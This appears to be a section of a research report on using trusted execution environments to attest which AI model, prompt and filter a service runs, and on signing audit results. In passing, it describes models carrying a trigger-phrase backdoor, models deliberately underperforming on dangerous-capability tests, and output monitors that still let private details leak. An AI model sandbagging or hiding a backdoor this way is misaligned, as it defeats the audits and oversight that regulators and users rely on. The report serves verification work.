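Evidence that depends on two makers is harder to forge than evidence that depends on one, if the makers are independent. If each has a 1% chance of being compromised, a forger who needs to compromise both has a 0.01% chance. Apple applies this idea to the most sensitive components of its system in Google's data centres. Apple controls its own hardware from manufacture to operation, so it has to trust fewer suppliers there, but Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach note that outsiders can't verify the result. A government could put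 pressure on both makers at once if both were in its territory, so they need to be legally as well as technically independent. The Ritual engineer suspects that Intel and AMD keep copies of their chips' root keys, which a government could order them to hand over, but admits that this is speculation.

### A commercial host, a criminal group and a state

The same report can be good evidence against one adversary and poor evidence against another.

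| Adversary | Access to the machines | Most useful safeguards | Main weakness that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial host | Its own servers, or rented ones that it can't open | Third-party data centres, audits of answers, penalties | A host that owns its building and has few witnesses |
| Criminal group | Machines it buys, or an insider at the host | Lists of approved machines, guards, separation of staff duties | A bribed or coerced employee |
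| State | Any machine in its territory, and perhaps the chip maker | Inspection, makers in several countries, checks that don't rely on the chips | A backdoor added before delivery |

Ansari expects commercial actors to look mostly for software mistakes, such as poorly protected firmware, and sees physical attacks as realistic for well-funded groups outside the law. The 2025 finding suggests this division is too sharp, because university researchers did the work, and a company with its own servers and competent engineers could presumably do the same. Such a company is more likely to be deterred by what it would lose if an employee reported it. A host that saves a few per cent on hardware by quantising a model has little reason to risk a fraud case, particularly when it could quietly rename the product instead.

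A criminal group would usually use a false report to get something else, such as the key to a developer's weights or prompts from customers who think they have reached a protected machine. Lists of approved machines work well against this, because a report signed with a key from a server the group bought itself will be rejected.

A state has the most options, including a backdoor added at the factory. Ansari considers attacking thousands of chips one at a time impractical even for a state, but cheating on a single deployed model may involve only a few servers. Ansari quotes a RAND report's warning that the security features of existing chips "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Today's attestation reports shouldn't be the main evidence in any agreement between rivals.

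### Tests that would settle the dispute

Much of this disagreement concerns quantities that nobody has publicly measured. Independent teams could receive listed and sealed machines for a year, under secure conditions, and report only how much the first successful attack cost and how much each further machine added. If the cost per machine stayed high, advocates could reasonably claim that large-scale cheating is too expensive to be worthwhile. If it fell close to zero, the sceptics' comparison with broken disc players would be hard to reject. Inspectors who didn't know which machines the teams had opened could then try to identify them, so that treaty designers could use a measured detection rate instead of assuming one.

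Revocation is easier to test. A cloud company could announce that it had retired the key of one of its own machines, keep sending reports from that machine to volunteer customers, and count the days until each customer's software rejected them. It could also move a registered machine to a warehouse and see whether anyone noticed. If the software rejected the reports within hours, a stolen key would be useful only briefly after someone discovered the theft. Acceptance after several months would support Gloria Z's warning about complacency.

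Checking whether the chip makers can be trusted requires a different test. A laboratory could receive several hundred chips built to a published design, a few of them deliberately but harmlessly altered, and try to find the altered ones without destroying the rest. Until laboratories can do this reliably, a state that distrusts the country where the chips were made has no good technical reason to accept the chips' signatures.

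## Whether the right weights mean the right behaviour

Even if the hardware is genuine, its signing key has never left the chip, and the host has loaded the approved weights, a regulator can't conclude that the service behaves as the model did in its tests. The weights are only one of the things that determine an answer.

### What shapes an answer besides the weights

| What the host can change | What can happen with the same weights |
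|---|---|
| System prompt, the hidden instructions that come before a conversation | The model takes on another role, refuses different requests or promotes certain products |
| Adapter, a small set of extra weights | The model behaves as if someone had trained it further |
| Numerical precision at run time | Close choices between words go the other way |
| Sampling settings | Answers become more random or more repetitive |
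| Filters on prompts and answers | Harmful text gets through, or harmless text doesn't |
| Tools, such as web search | The model gains new information or the power to act |
| Retrieved documents | The answer repeats whatever errors the documents contain |
| Routing | Another model answers |

Adapters are the easiest of these to overlook. A model stores much of what it has learned in large grids of numbers. If W is one of these grids, a common kind of adapter adds the product of two much thinner grids, B and A, so the model in effect uses

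W + BA

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 grid, it has about 16.8 million numbers. With B and A each 16 numbers wide, the adapter has 131,072, or 0.8% as many. The file that contains W doesn't change, so its hash stays the same even if the adapter overrides the model's safety training.

The host usually fixes the system prompt, adapters, precision and filters when it starts the service, so the launch measurement can include them along with the weights. Retrieved documents, tool results and the earlier conversation differ with every request, so only a record made when the model answers can cover them.

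### Two services with the same weights

Imagine that two companies run the open-weight model that a health regulator has approved for advising patients. Company A's system prompt tells the model to send anyone with chest pain to emergency care, and its filter blocks answers that recommend dangerous doses. Company B's prompt tells the model to offer a paid consultation first. B runs the same filter program as A, but has raised the threshold so far that the filter blocks almost nothing. Their measurements might look like this (the values are invented):

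| Item | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4e1c… | 4e1c… |
| Serving software | 90b7… | 90b7… |
| Filter program | c804… | c804… |
| Filter settings | 6b9e… | e2d1… |
| System prompt | a35d… | 17f2… |

A regulator that checked only the first three rows would pass both services, but the services differ in the last two rows. The regulator also has to read the serving software's code to confirm that it sends every answer through the filter.

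One hash over all five items would also reveal a difference, but the regulator couldn't tell whether company B had disabled a safeguard or corrected a comma in the prompt. Separate hashes let the regulator apply a strict rule to the filter and a looser one to the prompt.

A company may want to keep its prompt secret and publish only the hash. This works for a long prompt, which nobody could guess, but not for a setting such as a threshold between 0.00 and 1.00 in steps of 0.01. Anyone could hash all 101 values and see which one matched, so the company should append a long random number to the setting before hashing it.

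### An exact copy of a flawed model

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that attestation proves "code identity, not benignity". Attesting a model's weights likewise identifies the model without showing that it behaves well. If a model writes insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt, and the regulator approved it after tests that didn't include that phrase, every machine that passes attestation will have the flaw.

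A customer who checks the signature on a response can confirm that it came from the model they chose, even if that model has had most of its safety behaviour removed. Phala, a company that sells attested inference, offers a version of Google's Gemma 4 altered to remove most of its refusals. According to Phala's listing, the original refused 100 out of 100 test requests and the altered version refuses 11. Phala runs the altered version in a TEE with an Nvidia H200, signs its responses, and describes the alteration openly.

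Attestation can make a flaw harder to fix. Correcting the weights changes their hash, so the corrected model fails the check until somebody approves it. Until then, the host has to serve the flawed version or stop the service. A regulator could avoid this by approving emergency changes to the filter in advance, or by setting up a quick review for small corrections.

### Why an honest conversion breaks the match

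Hosts often quantise a model for good reasons and with the developer's permission. Suppose one weight is 0.7342. An engineer storing weights in steps of 0.1 would round it to 0.7, while another using steps of 0.08 would round it to 0.72. Both choices are reasonable, but they produce different files, and neither file's hash matches the original's. The developer can publish a reference hash for each version it makes itself, but not for every conversion a host might make.

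Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose doing the conversion inside a TEE. The developer sends the model to an attested TEE, which quantises it, hashes both versions and signs a statement that the quantised version came from the original. A relying party that trusts the original hash can then accept the new one.

The statement shows where the new file came from, but the new model may still behave differently. In tests by Schnabl and colleagues, the 16-bit version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answered 58.9% of 500 general-knowledge questions correctly, and the 4-bit version 51.4%. The two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in, so precision may not explain the whole gap. The 4-bit model's score varied between 48.6% and 52.6% on different machines, which they attribute to randomness in the model's choice of words. In earlier work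 on a much larger Llama model, quantisation lowered the score on similar questions by only 0.4 percentage points. A regulator therefore can't assume a standard loss and should test the model again after conversion.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could audit the small quantised model and deploy the full one, using the signed link between the two to show that the audit is a valid approximation. The link can't show this, because it contains no evidence about how closely the two models' answers agree.

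### When only the developer knows what the hash means

An outsider who checks a closed model has only the developer's word for what its hash identifies. Imamura (2026) says in *Attestable Audit* that this verifier learns that "something with this digest is running inside the TEE" and must trust the developer for everything else. He traces the point to a 2004 paper in which Sadeghi and Stüble argued that parties that rely on attestation care about a program's properties, not which exact program has them.

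Without forging anything, a dishonest developer could give the regulator a carefully trained model to test, then publish the hash of a different model and serve that one. Every customer would see a match. To prevent this, the regulator must compute the hash of the file it tests, or rely on hardware that does so.

### Machines outside the attested set

A company can pass every challenge on its attested machines while its other machines run an unapproved model. Customers are protected from this if their software refuses to connect to unattested machines, but most won't have such software.

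A regulator can look for such machines by requiring a signed certificate with every answer and then buying answers as an ordinary customer. If the company sends 20% of requests to unattested machines, the chance that at least one of 30 purchased answers lacks a valid certificate is

1 − 0.8^30 ≈ 99.9%

as long as the company can't recognise the regulator's accounts. Unlike the statistical tests of a model's answers, this check doesn't require a copy of the model.

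Routing between companies creates a further gap. Many programs reach AI models through a router, an intermediary that chooses an account with a provider such as OpenAI or Google and passes the request on. The router can read and alter everything that passes through it. Xie and colleagues built one whose sensitive part, 851 lines of code, runs in a TEE. The customer's software withholds the prompt until it has checked the attestation, and the router can then send the text only to destinations its measured code allows. This added about six milliseconds to each request and blocked the four kinds of attack they tested, including altered commands and stolen passwords.

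The router's owner still chooses which account handles the request, and Xie and colleagues don't claim to prove that choice correct. They also assume the provider is honest and don't require it to attest anything. The customer knows that nobody altered the text on its way to and from the provider, but has no evidence of which model the provider used.

### Signing each answer together with its context

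A record of each answer can cover the prompt, the documents and the filter's decision as well as the weights. In *LAMINATOR* (2024), Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues called such a record an inference card and produced it for small classifiers on Intel's SGX. A design from September 2026 does this for language models. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, wanted several parties to put questions to a model about one another's private data without seeing the data. For each answer, the TEE signs

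Hash(π, σ_in, σ_M, output), nonce

where π is the system prompt, σ_in is a signed hash of the inputs, and σ_M is a signed hash of the weights, including any adapter. A second model, the monitor, reads the answer to see whether it reveals anything private, and the TEE signs that verdict in a separate record. If the monitor objects, a third model rewrites the answer, and the TEE signs the rewrite too.

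With such records, the regulator could tell the two health companies apart by checking one answer from each, if it had reference hashes for the prompts and filters. The formula has no separate term for sampling settings, so the measured software would have to fix their values.

Duddu and He tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100. Hashing the weights took about a minute and was done only once, when the service started. After that, attestation added 0.07 to 0.13% to the running time for questions about a single document. They cut this to 0.005% or less by having the hardware certify a signing key inside the TEE and using that key to sign the individual records. Checking the answers took far longer than signing them. A model took 2 to 3 seconds to answer, the monitor took 8.6 seconds to check the answer, and the third model took 29.4 seconds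 to rewrite it.

A signed filter verdict doesn't guarantee that an answer contains no private details. When attackers asked one model, Gemma 2, to describe or spell out such details, they obtained them word for word in about 5% of attempts, even after extra training and with the monitor switched on. The signed records for those answers would still be valid, because the monitor did examine them. Duddu and He may also have undercounted leaks of paraphrased details, because they used the same kind of model, Qwen3-8B, as both the monitor and the judge of whether anything had leaked.

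Signing can be much slower if the system hashes the weights every time. In January 2026, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, described a more general framework, which signs an operation together with hashes of everything that went into it and came out. They also used an Intel processor and an H100. These are their times for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1:

| Operation | Without signed measurements | With them |
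|---|---|---|
| Answering a single prompt | 14.5 seconds | 43.3 seconds |
| A session of 50 prompts | 227 seconds | 256 seconds |
| Quantising the model | 774 seconds | 813 seconds |
| Knowledge test, questions held in memory | 7.7 minutes | 7.9 minutes |
| Knowledge test, questions read from disk | 7.8 minutes | 8.8 minutes |

Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead of 66% for a single answer, measured as a share of the new total time, which means the answer took three times as long as before. About 27 of the extra seconds went on hashing, mostly of the model's 15 gigabytes of weights. In the longer session, the same hashing covered 50 prompts. A service that hashed its weights only at start-up would avoid most of the overhead.

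### Attaching a test result to the hash

Hardware that can sign an answer can also sign the result of a safety test. Relying parties could then check for the property they care about instead of a particular weights file.

Schnabl and colleagues designed a scheme for an auditor and a developer who don't trust each other. The auditor sends a TEE the test questions and the code that marks the answers, and the developer sends it the weights, all in encrypted form. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can tamper with the result, and publishes a signed statement that contains the score and hashes of the model and the test. The developer never sees the questions and so can't train the model on them. When a customer later uses the model, the TEE checks that the weights have the audited hash and signs each answer together with the audit result.

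The paper's system ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no access to graphics processors. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor outside one. By the paper's own figures, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the graphics processor. The paper gives the ratio as 21.7, but that figure is for an ordinary processor without an enclave, which cost less than half as much as the enclave.

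Much of that cost disappears on newer hardware. Chantasantitam and colleagues ran their knowledge test on an H100 in confidential mode, and signing the result added only a few per cent when the questions fitted in protected memory. For larger sets they leave the questions on disk and hash each one as the model reads it. They combine the hashes by multiplication,

h(d₁‖1) × h(d₂‖2) × … × h(d_n‖n)

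where d_i is the record at position i, and they keep only the remainder after dividing by a very large prime number. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the program can read the records at random, while the position inside each hash exposes anyone who rearranges them. Each record takes about 2.3 milliseconds. The knowledge test had some 28,000 records, which accounts for the extra minute in the table.

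Imamura's scheme, presented in October 2026, deals with the closed models for which an outsider has no reference hash. (It is separate from the similarly named one by Schnabl and colleagues.) For model weights it would work like this:

1. Someone publishes an auditing program, so that anybody can inspect it and calculate the measurement it should have.
2. The developer runs that program on its secret weights inside a TEE. The TEE signs the weights' hash, the test's settings and the verdict.
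3. When the model goes into service, open-source serving software in another TEE hashes the weights it loads and includes the hash in its attestation report.
4. The relying party checks that the two hashes match. It then knows that the model in service is the one that received the verdict, without having seen the weights.

So far Imamura has built only the part that signs an audit, and has tried it using SGX, with a security scanner auditing a Python script. This shows that the signing works, but not what resources auditing a large model would take. He takes the quality of the test as given and leaves relying parties to decide how much to trust a verdict.

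He also points out that a developer can run many audits and show only the good ones. If a model has a 10% chance of passing a test by luck, 20 attempts give it an

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

chance of at least one pass. Imamura advises relying parties to specify the test's settings in advance. For a test with random answers they should probably also fix the random seed, or require the developer to log every attempt.

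Companies have begun to build such tools. The open-source ManaTEE, which TikTok started in 2024, puts a hash of the model in the attestation report that accompanies a test result. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot of "double-blind" evaluations in a protected environment on Google's cloud, where the evaluator can't see the weights and the model's owner can't see the test prompts. When the model is Google's, the evaluator has to trust hardware in Google's own building to keep the prompts from Google.

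### Examining the inside of a model

These schemes mostly test a model by its answers. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that such tests can't reliably detect suppressed abilities or dangerous knowledge that a developer has failed to fully remove. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, also called for outside evaluators to study what happens inside a model. Developers seldom allow this because they fear losing control of the weights.

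In 2026 the Brussels think tank Pour Demain tested whether a TEE could remove that fear. It ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, in confidential mode on eight Nvidia H200s. The evaluators attached vllm-lens, a tool from Britain's AI Security Institute that copies the model's internal values as each layer runs. They could study those values, while controls on what left the TEE were meant to stop them from taking the weights. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports the results on the website of Tinfoil, which supplied the platform.

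With the instrumentation tool running, confidential mode made the model 33 to 38% slower. The paper's text gives this range for GLM-5.1, but its table lists 33.4% for GLM-5.1, and the 38.3% seems to come from another, unnamed model. Without the tool, confidential mode slowed GLM-5.1 by 6.7%.

The difference comes from the delay that confidential mode adds to each command. Servers normally limit this delay by bundling the commands for a token. But a bundle skips the code that copies out internal values, so the tool makes the server send every command separately. When Pour Demain sent the commands separately without attaching the tool, confidential mode slowed the server by 33.1%, nearly as much as with the tool attached. A version of the tool that slowed only the layers under study could avoid much of this slowdown.

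The percentages compare the instrumented model with and without confidential mode, so they leave out the larger slowdown, which comes from the tool itself. For the unnamed model, a task that normally took 0.445 seconds took 1.567 seconds with the tool and 2.168 seconds with both the tool and confidential mode, almost five times as long. That is acceptable for an audit lasting a few days, but not for a service that answers customers. The experiment measured speed, so it can't show whether looking inside GLM-5.1 would reveal a danger that ordinary questions miss.

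### What a signed test result takes for granted

A signed score is good evidence that a certain program gave a certain model that score. Whether the score matters depends on the test. Schnabl et al. and Chantasantitam et al., for instance, used questions that test a model's knowledge, and a model can score well on them and still help someone make a weapon.

The size of the test matters too. If a model gives no harmful answers to 500 prompts, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 0.6%, because

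(1 − 0.006)^500 ≈ 5%

A service that handled a million similar prompts a day could produce up to 6,000 harmful answers daily and still be consistent with its test score. People trying to cause harm will also choose their prompts more carefully than most test designers do.

Schnabl and colleagues mention that some models deliberately do badly on tests for dangerous abilities. A TEE would sign the low score like any other. Hiding the questions from the developer doesn't help if the model can recognise a test.

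The evaluators may also have lacked what they needed to test the model well. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that outside evaluators often get limited access and information and little time, which can make their work less rigorous. TEEs could help with access by reducing the developer's risk in granting it, but they can't give evaluators more time.

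Finally, the test and the service have to use the same system. A score for the weights alone doesn't apply to company B's service, because that service uses a different prompt and a weakened filter. The auditor should therefore test the complete configuration and sign the hashes of all its parts, or test several likely configurations and approve only those.

### Comparing test scores with behaviour in use

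The experiments with these schemes measured speed, cost and test scores, but didn't check whether a model's score predicted its behaviour in use. Signed records of each answer would make such a study much easier. Auditors could collect attested scores for several dozen services before launch. Some months later, with customers' permission, they could draw a random sample of answers from each service and have people who didn't know the scores judge the answers. The records would confirm that each answer came from the weights, prompt and filter that the audit covered. If services with better scores produced clearly fewer harmful answers, regulators would have reason to rely on the scores.

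The auditors would have to begin with fairly common failures, because finding about 30 cases of a fault that occurs once in 10,000 answers would require judging 300,000 answers from a single service.

To test how well audits find rare and hidden faults, researchers need to plant some. One team could secretly train a known flaw into half of a set of models. Other teams could then audit all the models, some seeing only the answers and others looking inside with tools like vllm-lens. If the teams that looked inside found many more of the flaws, regulators would have good reason to accept the fivefold slowdown.

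Researchers could also change one audited service step by step, by rewording the prompt, adding an adapter or lowering the precision, and record when the original score stops predicting its behaviour. Regulators could then use the results to decide which hashes must match exactly and which changes a host may make without a new audit.
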